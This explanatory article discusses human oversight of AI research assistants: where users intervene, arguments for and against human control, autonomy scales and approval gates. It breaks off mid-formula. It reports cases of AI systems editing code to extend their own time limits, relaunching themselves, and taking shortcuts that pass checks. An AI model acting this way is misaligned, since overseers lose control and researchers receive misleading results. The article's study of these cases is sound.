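# Human oversight of AI research assistants: levels of user control and whether people use them

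## What an AI research assistant does and where a person can step in

An AI research assistant is an AI system that does research tasks for a user, such as searching the literature, writing and running code, analyzing data or drafting a report. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message at a time, it works through a series of steps without waiting for a new instruction at each one. Human oversight means supervising the assistant so that someone notices and corrects its errors. The user can do this before the assistant starts, while it works and after it finishes.

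Much of the evidence on how people oversee AI assistants comes from software developers, who adopted these tools first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by AI systems built on the company's models and attributed nearly half of them to software engineering. Findings about programmers only partly apply to other researchers, because a programmer can often check the work by running a test.

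### From a goal to a result

AI research assistants are a type of agent. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) adds that an agent makes its own plan for reaching the user's goal, and excludes tools that only auto-complete code.

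The user states a goal, usually in ordinary language and often with files attached. A language model turns the goal into a plan, which may be a written list of steps or only a few lines of intermediate text. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as running a script, opening a file or fetching a paper. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the output, such as a table or an error message. The model reads the output and chooses its next action. This cycle repeats until the model delivers a result or stops to ask a question, or the user halts it. A run is the period from the user's instruction to the point where the assistant stops. The trace is the record of what the assistant did during the run, including its messages, tool calls and file changes.

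A result may be a two-page report with one chart, while the trace behind it fills thousands of lines. This matters for oversight because the report leaves out most of the history. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) points out that a final report does not by itself show which negative results redirected an investigation, or whether a late claim rests on an early mistake in the analysis. People outside the project often have no trace to consult. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, most of them for computational research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% had they released the traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run.

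### Three kinds of research assistant

Where the user stands during the work differs a good deal from one product to another.

With coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a scientist can ask for an analysis, look at the code, and ask for changes in the next message. Queen and colleagues call these agents locally steerable, but point out that the scientist has to break a long investigation into tasks, pull the evidence together, and keep track of what the agent has already tried, over days or weeks.

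"Deep research" tools write reports from sources they find online. Google added one to its Gemini assistant in December 2024, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. OpenAI said at launch that its tool would take 5 to 30 minutes to run. The user asks a question, may clarify its scope, and then waits for a report with citations. Few users would retrace the searches, so checking a report mostly means opening the sources it cites.

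End-to-end "AI scientists", such as Kosmos and AutoDiscovery, do the most on their own. The scientist supplies an objective and data, the system decides what to investigate, and the scientist sees the findings after the run. Queen and colleagues consider both this role and the turn-by-turn supervision of coding agents unsatisfactory. Their own system lets a scientist choose the next hypothesis between rounds of otherwise autonomous work. They also describe verifier-guided agents, such as AlphaEvolve, which search for solutions using a program that scores every attempt. These agents can search without a person, but most scientific questions have no such scoring program.

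The boundaries depend on how people use a product as much as on the product itself. In one comparison, Queen and colleagues gave a coding agent a fixed goal and ran it in a loop without a scientist redirecting it. It classified variable stars with 84.05% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class), compared with 85.12% for Kosmos. Someone who uses a coding agent this way is involved at the start and the end, like the user of an AI scientist.

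Longer runs have the same effect, though everyday runs have been short. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code run, measured from start to stop, lasted around 45 seconds. Only about one run in a thousand exceeded 45 minutes in early January 2026, but that threshold had been under 25 minutes in late September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* product page of June 2026, a newer model, Fable 5, "can work for days at a time" inside a coding agent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. That was a showcase, so it is weak evidence about typical use.

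Companies also describe the size of a task by how long it would take a person, which can differ from how long the agent runs. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, but the agent may have finished in minutes. The same distinction applies to the "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines it as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

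### Four points at which people step in

Dhanorkar and colleagues give the most useful account of what users do at each stage. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. All 17 used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers identified four forms of oversight: limits the user sets in advance (which they call a priori control), joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterwards. They present this division as an organizing device, and it partly reflects their interview questions, since they asked specifically about the time before, during and after a run.

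An invented example shows what each form can catch. A researcher at a clinic wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments. The researcher has a spreadsheet of 4,000 appointments, and staff sent reminders before 2,000 of them. The attendance column is blank in 300 rows. The researcher knows that a blank means the patient never came and nobody at the front desk closed the record, but the assistant cannot tell this from the spreadsheet.

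**Limits in advance.** Before giving any instruction, the researcher removes the patients' names, makes the original file read-only and turns off internet access. At the start of every run, the assistant also reads a standing instruction file that requires it to report any rows it leaves out. Some developers in the study took similar steps. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the instruction file "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone, and one used an agent that another team had configured. Several felt they had little control over how the agent operated, whatever the settings.

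**Joint planning.** The researcher asks for a plan and gets four steps: load the data, clean it, compare the two rates of missed appointments, and draw a chart. The blank rows are easiest to deal with at this stage, because "clean it" involves an unstated decision about them, which the researcher could uncover with one question. Developers in the study drafted plans with their agents, split the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the central lines of code themselves. They found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One told the agent to use Python even where that seemed obvious. An experienced researcher can easily forget to explain what a blank cell means, because that seems obvious too.

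**Monitoring.** As the assistant runs its script, one line of the trace records that it dropped 300 rows with missing values. Someone reading the trace could stop it there. Most of the developers never proactively looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in did not always help. One participant redirected an agent, but it failed to get back on track, so the participant stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the participants delegated small, quick tasks. If so, the finding may not hold for runs that last hours.

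**Review afterwards.** The assistant reports that patients missed 10.5% of appointments with a reminder and 11.1% without one, and concludes that reminders make little difference. Counting the blanks as missed appointments raises the rates to 15% with a reminder and 20% without one. The table below shows the arithmetic.

| | Reminder | No reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Marked as missed | 200 | 200 |
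| Blank | 100 | 200 |
| Missed rate, blanks dropped | 200 of 1,900 (10.5%) | 200 of 1,800 (11.1%) |
| Missed rate, blanks counted as missed | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 400 of 2,000 (20%) |

This is a silent error, a fault that leaves the output looking right and the available checks passing. The script ran without an error message, and its percentages are correct for the rows it kept. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 report by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) on interviews with 17 scientists, lists things to establish about a delegated analysis, including which methods the system used, which files it accessed and whether the results reproduce. The clinic could catch the error by asking about the methods or by comparing the 3,700 rows in the analysis with the 4,000 in the spreadsheet. Reproducing the results would not help, since the same script gives the same wrong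 answer every time.

The developers discussed review more than any other form of oversight, and they reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow because there was a lot of code and it was unfamiliar. Each correction then required another review, because the agent might have changed other things while fixing the fault.

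### Having a control and using it well

In the clinic example, the researcher could have caught the mistake at three points, but might have missed it at all of them. Even when a product offers an editable plan, a stop button and a full trace, a user might accept the plan without reading it and only skim the conclusion.

The interviews show how this happens among people who take oversight seriously. The developers had more material than they could read, so they relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed summaries for anything odd, and some trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to limited time. That seems fair, but they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, and in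 the clinic the assistant followed its plan exactly and still got the answer wrong.

The last of those shortcuts is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. One participant, working with an unfamiliar software library, said they would usually "have to trust the model". Complacency is a related failure of attention in which a person checks an automated system less than its reliability warrants, typically because it has worked well so far. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention caused by answering many similar permission requests, until the person clicks "yes" without considering the request.

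In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described similar problems in industrial control rooms, which she called the "ironies of automation." Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over when one occurs, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. The developers who complained about reviewing code they had not written faced a version of this problem. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size.

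Usage figures show that researchers step in some of the time. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for greater expertise. They may also have checked other answers outside the chat. At OpenAI, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks worth four to eight hours of human work in the six months before the company published its September report.

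That share is changing quickly. In OpenAI's November figures, summarized in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of such tasks without human intervention in October, up from 13% in March. For tasks worth two to four hours, the proportion rose from 23% to 46%. Every unaided success makes the next check look less worthwhile, so an overseer may end up with the job Bainbridge described, waiting for failures that rarely happen.

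## Why keep a person in control, and the case against

There are at least five arguments for supervising agents, even if they finish more and more tasks unaided. These arguments support different amounts of control, which is one reason people who favor human oversight disagree about what it should involve.

### Gaps in the goal

No user can spell out everything an assistant needs to know. The assistant has to decide whatever the user left open, and it will make some choices the user would have rejected. The user therefore needs a chance to find those choices and change them. Passi and Singh (2026) make this argument in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what an agent does, and argue that a user who delegates a task also gives up the judgment about how to do it.

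An early example comes from the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate machine-learning research, from the first idea to the finished paper. Its developers put a time limit on experiments, which they meant to be fixed. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, some experiments overran, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The system's job was to edit the experiment's code, and a longer limit was one way to get the experiment to finish. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this general pattern, in which machine-learning methods often deliver what people asked for but not what they wanted.

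Some of the system's guesses helped. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and the system caught and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper. An assistant that stopped at every gap would be of little use, but a user who sees only the result cannot tell a helpful guess from a harmful one.

### Valid methods and someone to answer for them

A research result counts as evidence because of the method behind it, so a correct answer is not enough. An agent may improvise steps that no one in the field would accept, and someone who knows the field therefore has to be able to judge how the agent reached its result.

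Passi and Singh studied a laboratory where scientists were testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to use recordings of fruit flies to compare their walking speed with a light on and off. The laboratory's practice was to compute averages for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

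Automatic checks often miss such faults. *OpenAI4S* (2026), which presents an open-source research agent, acknowledges that the agent's completion checks do not establish scientific validity. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) describes a cruder failure, in which the system set out to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but its code kept the value at 2 throughout. The code ran, and the system did not detect that the experiment was invalid.

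A better automatic reviewer might catch both faults, so this argument shows that methods need competent review, but not that the reviewer must always be human. Accountability is another reason to involve a person. When a result misleads a clinic or a journal's readers, somebody has to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. An AI system cannot bear them, so the duty falls on people. People can fairly be held responsible only for choices they could see and change, so whoever answers for the work needs real control over it.

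Researchers already accept responsibility even for work they have largely delegated. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies, screen them and extract the results. The three researchers took full responsibility for the paper's content and conclusions. They audited 30 papers at each of three stages, in a process that began with 15,495 records, and call this audit a sanity check. A second AI agent, built on a different family of models, checked a larger sample.

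Passi and Singh warn that users can remain formally accountable when they can no longer see how an agent made its decisions, and then serve mainly to take the blame. They want the companies that build agents and the organizations that adopt them to share the responsibility. The argument from accountability therefore does not by itself justify giving users more control. It requires that control and responsibility go together, which an organization can also achieve by making someone else answerable.

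### Changing preferences and mistaken aims

Even a user who states a goal perfectly may want something different an hour later, because results change which questions seem worth asking. The assistant keeps working from the original instruction until it receives a new one, so the user needs a way to redirect it mid-task. For example, if the clinic's researcher saw a chart showing that most of the blank attendance records came from one front desk, the researcher might decide to study record-keeping instead of reminders.

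Passi and Singh observe that scientists constantly judge which observations count and when to revise a line of analysis. Direct evidence from agents is more limited. Anthropic attributed 5% of the interruptions of its coding agent to users changing requirements mid-task. That figure comes overwhelmingly from software work and excludes users who waited for the agent to stop before changing course.

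The broadest argument for keeping a person in control is that developers cannot yet be certain that training has given a model the aims they intended. People lose little by keeping the ability to stop or correct a model whose aims are right, but if its aims are wrong, that ability may be all that limits the damage. They should therefore keep it, at least until they have better grounds for trust. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, insisting that people must be able to say "no" when a system departs from human values and goals. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

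The AI Scientist needed human correction on a much smaller scale and showed no sign of hostile aims. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in.

This argument requires only that a person can reliably stop the system, so it gives no reason to have them approve ordinary steps. But the system must not be able to change the stopping mechanism. As the time-limit case shows, a limit offers little protection if it is in code the system can edit.

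### The cost of checking every step

People delegate work to save time, and they lose that saving if they must review every action. Passi and Singh, who favor more oversight, concede that such review would remove much of an agent's practical value. They cite a case in which researchers asked a system of five agents a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Someone reading at an ordinary speed would need about half an hour to check an answer consisting of two city names. The burden also grows with the length of the run, so step-by-step control takes the most time on the long tasks where delegation could be most useful.

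This is a decisive objection to having a person approve every action, but a much weaker one to having them approve a few, provided someone can identify the ones that matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so requiring approval only for those would rarely delay anyone.

In research, though, the steps that matter may look routine. The agent that relied on one fly and the assistant that dropped the clinic's blank records both made their mistakes in ordinary analysis code. Neither did anything irreversible, and the harm would have come later, when people believed the results.

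### Approval without scrutiny

A more troubling objection is that people approve things without reading them, so their control gives only false assurance. Green (2021) develops this objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, using a survey of 41 policy documents. The documents concern tools such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, another 14 emphasize that officials may use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

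Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection, because most research finds that people cannot provide the oversight they require. People accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

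Besides criticizing inattentive reviewers, Green argues that requiring human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so governments adopt tools they would otherwise have had to defend. When a tool fails, its vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output. People can be worse off under this kind of oversight than if the agency openly admitted that nobody was checking.

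The same thing could happen if a laboratory lets an assistant analyze patient data because "a scientist reviews everything," but the scientist only skims the results. But much of Green's evidence concerns officials who must act on a prediction about a person before anyone can know whether it is right. A researcher can often rerun an analysis, open a cited source or count the rows before relying on a result. Even among the government cases, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were an exception because they overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

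Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms either. Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could start using the algorithm. Before relying on its reviewers, a research group could apply the central idea by testing whether they catch errors.

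### When adding a person makes results worse

Even a conscientious reviewer may do harm by overruling an assistant that was right. The main evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 that the researchers screened. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues reported a newer synthesis that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

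Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Positive values in the table mean the combination of human and AI did better. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
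| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

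One set of experiments shows the contrast using the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. When it was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human involvement will lower accuracy on more and more tasks as AI systems improve, which is the strongest objection to keeping a person in control.

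The 2024 analysis is somewhat indirect evidence about supervision, because in more than 95% of its systems a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, rather than setting a goal for an agent, inspecting a long run or stopping it. Research involves both choosing from fixed options and creating open-ended work such as text, and the results differed between the two. The loss appeared when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). The estimate for open-ended work was positive but uncertain (*g* = 0.19, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48).

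The comparison with "the better of the two" also depends on scores that the experimenters had. A researcher with a new question usually lacks those scores, and so doesn't know which of the two should do the task. The experiments measured task performance but not accountability or the ability to stop a system that goes badly wrong. A laboratory might sensibly accept slightly lower average accuracy in return for protection against a rare disaster.

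The findings do count against second-guessing an assistant on steps that it does better. Dividing the work may be wiser, since combinations in the 2026 synthesis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This result was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to settle the matter. Results also varied widely between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts much about a particular research assistant.

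### Three positions on what a person must control

These arguments leave room for three positions on what the person has to do.

Mitchell and colleagues come close to the view that a person must decide the consequential steps. They rank systems on five levels, from a model whose output doesn't affect the program's next step to an agent that writes and runs new code, and argue that risk rises as users give up control. They oppose "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run code beyond preset constraints, but accept semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit and foresee harms.

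For evidence, they analyzed the benefits and harms that product descriptions, surveys and earlier research attribute to agents. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They call human judgment essential, particularly for high-stakes decisions, but do not list the steps that a person must approve. Their definition of full autonomy also depends on the phrase "beyond preset constraints." Nearly every assistant that analyzes data writes and runs new code, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on the limits set for it.

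**Anthropic argues that a person need only be able to intervene when it matters.** It opposes rules that would make people approve every action, which it says would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It notes that experienced users of its coding agent let more actions through automatically but also interrupt more often. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in light rules. It acknowledges that this shift from approving to interrupting may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Passi and Singh raise the harder problem that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell when to press it. The fly analysis, for example, produced a tidy file with plausible numbers, which gave nobody a reason to pause it.

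**A person should set limits that software enforces.** Sakana's developers drew this lesson from their own system. They recommended running it in a strict sandbox (an isolated environment), with restricted internet access and a cap on storage. Other research systems work this way. In *CodeScientist* (2025), an agent's experiments run in a container that ends any experiment that exceeds the user's time limit. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets its coding agent adjust its own time limit, but only up to a fixed ceiling. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the code that an agent proposes cannot read or write files, use the network or make system calls. This restriction covers only part of the system, because the agents that write the code can still search the web.

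Limits like these hold when nobody is watching, but they can cover only what software can recognize. In CodeScientist, the container enforces the time limit. The prompt tells the agent to use less data rather than change the method if time runs short. It also tells the agent not to fake a procedure it is unsure how to implement, which it describes as a common error. No container can enforce either instruction, because a faked experiment can finish on time and stay within its permissions.

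A user can combine all three positions. At the clinic, the assistant needs someone who knows how the front desk works to decide how to count the blank records, because neither a read-only spreadsheet nor a stop button would settle that.

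## Choosing how much control the user keeps

Before a run starts, someone has to decide which choices the assistant may make alone and which it must leave to the user. That decision sets the user's level of control. Engineers faced the same question with remote-controlled machines long before AI agents existed, and their scales for levels of control still influence how people describe agents.

### From ten levels to four stages

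The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. From level 7 upward, it acts without consulting the person first. At level 7 it always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10, it acts without involving the person at all.

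These levels are easiest to tell apart when applied to one decision, such as what the clinic's assistant does with the 300 blank attendance records. At level 4, it would recommend dropping them and leave the choice to the researcher. At level 5, it would drop them only after the researcher approved. A researcher who gives a standing instruction to report any omitted rows is in effect asking for level 7. But an assistant that drops the rows and records this only in a line of the trace is working at about level 8, regardless of what is in the instruction file.

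*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Rating the stages separately shows which parts of the work the computer has taken over, unlike a single number for the whole system. In a literature review, for example, an assistant might search the databases by itself, extract results for the user to check, suggest studies for the user to exclude, and update the reference list automatically. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a design first by how it affects the people using it, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

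*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task with varying amounts of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation worked, performance improved most when it handled the last stage, carrying out the decision. When it failed, people who had been left out of that stage recovered less well. By analogy, a researcher may save the most time by letting an assistant run the code, but then struggle to take over when the code breaks. The analogy is loose, because the participants were controlling a changing situation and a researcher can usually stop to think.

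### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) classify agents by which of five roles the user plays. They illustrate each role with the same request, for a report on generative AI use in the United States that requires a literature review and data analysis. The agent's model and tools also stay the same, so only the division of control changes.

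| User's role | What the user can do | What the assistant does alone | In the literature review and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs all the work, and approves suggestions before they take effect | Offers suggestions, and otherwise acts only when called on | Suggests search terms, summarizes a report on request and completes lines of code as the user writes them |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks, changes the assistant's work or takes it over | Drafts a plan and works on its own tasks in parallel | Summarizes reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyzes the data |
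| Consultant | Comments, requests changes and pauses the work, but may be unable to edit it directly | Plans and works for long periods, asking for advice | Asks which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references are reliable |
| Approver | Specifies which actions need approval, answers those requests and supplies passwords | Makes all other decisions, including which data to use | Picks and analyzes a dataset, then asks the user to confirm the format of the report |
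| Observer | Reads the activity log and can shut the assistant down | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Turns the original request into a finished report with code and figures |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and don't have to raise it whenever the agent becomes more capable. Developers can have a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a weak one work unattended on a simple, well-defined task.

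For research, the difference between consultant and approver is especially important. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent asks a consultant what they want from a report, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. If the clinic's researcher were a consultant, the agent might ask what a blank attendance record means. If the researcher were an approver, the agent would propose dropping 300 incomplete rows. The proposal takes less time to answer, but it doesn't prompt the researcher to explain that blanks are missed appointments.

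Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. They warn that approvers may lose interest and approve requests carelessly, and that an agent with the wrong aims could exploit this. They add that an agent that needs only one easy approval to do something risky is about as dangerous as one that needs none. They concede that the observer role's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think the role may be justified when the agent works in a closed environment, or when developers can show that users would make the results worse.

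### Levels for research work

*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale of AI involvement in mathematics and machine-learning research. At Level 0, the researcher uses no AI. At Level 1, the AI is a "consultant", a chatbot that answers questions about, for example, a proof technique. At Level 2, it is a "typist" that writes code or text but does not run anything. At Level 3, it is a "collaborator", a coding agent that writes, runs and revises a program, then waits for the researcher to review the output and assign the next task. At Level 4, it is a "research associate" that follows a research plan through successive experiments for hours or days, while the researcher periodically reads its report and adjusts the priorities.

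The names on the two scales are easy to confuse because Zimmer and colleagues name the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name the user's. "Consultant" refers to a chatbot on Zimmer's scale and to a person advising a largely independent agent on Feng's.

A researcher at Level 4 of Zimmer and colleagues' scale is closest to Feng and colleagues' consultant, because the researcher approves the plan before work begins and can redirect the agent at any time. The agent can still work for long periods without intervention, and Zimmer and colleagues' longest autonomous session lasted over 20 hours. They regard course corrections as a normal part of Level 4, and their scale has no level at which the user can only shut the agent down.

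Their scale also separates writing code from running it, which the five user roles do not. A researcher who runs a script personally may notice a warning, or a count of 3,700 rows where there should be 4,000. At Level 3, the agent sees that output first and decides how to respond.

Zimmer and colleagues recommend Level 4 mainly when there are many possibilities to search. They warn that the agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail, and that the researcher must still review the work rigorously. Their advice draws on their own projects, and they did not compare the levels on the same tasks. They expect researchers to use several levels within one project.

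### What should decide the level

The choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how easily the user can check the result, and how well the user knows the subject.

The user has more reason to keep control when the stakes are high, particularly when a mistake would be permanent. At the clinic, a mistake in the analysis does little harm until the managers read the report and cancel the reminders. A user might therefore leave the assistant alone while it explores the data, but take back control before anyone else relies on the findings.

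A user who can check the result quickly and conclusively has less need to control the steps that led to it. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked is an extreme case, because the user mostly has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one. A literature review is much harder to check at the end. Opening the cited papers shows whether they support the review's claims, but not which relevant papers the assistant missed. The user therefore has more reason to control the search terms and the criteria for including a study.

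Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, which assumes that the user has that expertise. A user who understands statistics less well than the assistant gains little by approving each statistical choice. If the stakes are high and the user cannot judge the work, either someone better qualified has to review it or the assistant should not have permission to act.

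In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) doubt that a single scale can guide this decision. They argue that a "single autonomy ladder" hides the differences that matter most for usefulness and risk, and instead ask three questions: what the system has authority to change, how long its goals and permissions last, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. A narrow coding agent whose work passes through tests and a record of changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent clicking through an online account. Zhu and Cai propose, as an untested rule of thumb, letting a system do more only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures, recover from them safely and keep control.

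They also caution against assuming that an AI system can safely be left alone for as long as its 50% time horizon. This common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes successfully half the time. A system with an eight-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, and the test tasks are tidier than most real work.

Feng and colleagues propose a more direct test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. The least involvement that produces success determines the agent's level. A laboratory could try this with past analyses whose answers it trusts. But the test measures capability, and an agent that passes every task alone could still take an unacceptable risk on the next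 one. Feng and colleagues themselves insist that capability should not settle how much control the user keeps.

They also suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would need to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed. Even without certificates, a laboratory could likewise reconsider its settings when it gives an assistant access to a new database.

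### Different levels for different actions

The clinic's researcher knows how the front desk works but may know little about statistical tests, so they could reasonably keep some decisions and delegate others. The table shows one way to divide them.

| Action | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for published studies and read them | The assistant acts alone and keeps a log | It changes nothing, and anyone can repeat the search |
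| Run scripts on a copy of the spreadsheet | The assistant acts alone and reports what it did | The researcher can discard the output and start again |
| Decide how to count blank records | The assistant asks an open question | The answer depends on how the front desk works |
| Email the findings to the clinic's managers | The assistant waits for approval | Nobody can reliably take back an email |
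| Change the original spreadsheet | The assistant has no permission | The analysis doesn't require it |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of arrangement for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Designers should explicitly assign a form of oversight to money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and outside messages, though it need not be the same for each. Some products already support this. In a 2026 blog post, the developer Changkun describes how Claude Code sorts actions using lists of what to allow, deny and ask about.

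Such lists cannot separate research decisions from other actions, because permission to run Python scripts covers both drawing a chart and dropping 300 appointments from the data. To control a decision, the researcher has to specify it, for example by telling the assistant to ask before excluding any data. This works only if the assistant recognizes when it is excluding data.

### When an approval gate pays

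An approval gate is a point where the assistant must wait for a yes before it acts. Each gate takes time, so it is worth having only if it prevents enough damage.

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out a similar trade-off for software that can act, ask or do nothing. "Mixed initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that examined emails in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in between, and opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment when it was high.

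The boundaries depend on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that opening the calendar needlessly wastes 30 seconds, failing to open it when the user wants it wastes 10 seconds, and answering a question takes 5 seconds. If the user wants the calendar with probability *q*, the expected time lost is 30(1 − *q*) seconds for acting, 10*q* for doing nothing and 5 for asking. Asking wastes the least time when *q* is between 0.5 and about 0.83. These numbers are invented, but LookOut let users supply their own values or set the two boundaries directly.

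LookOut asked users what they wanted, and they could normally answer. A research assistant often asks the user whether an action is correct, and the user may get that wrong. A rule for approval gates therefore has to account for the user's mistakes.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is right, and *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without a gate, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. A gate changes the total in three ways:

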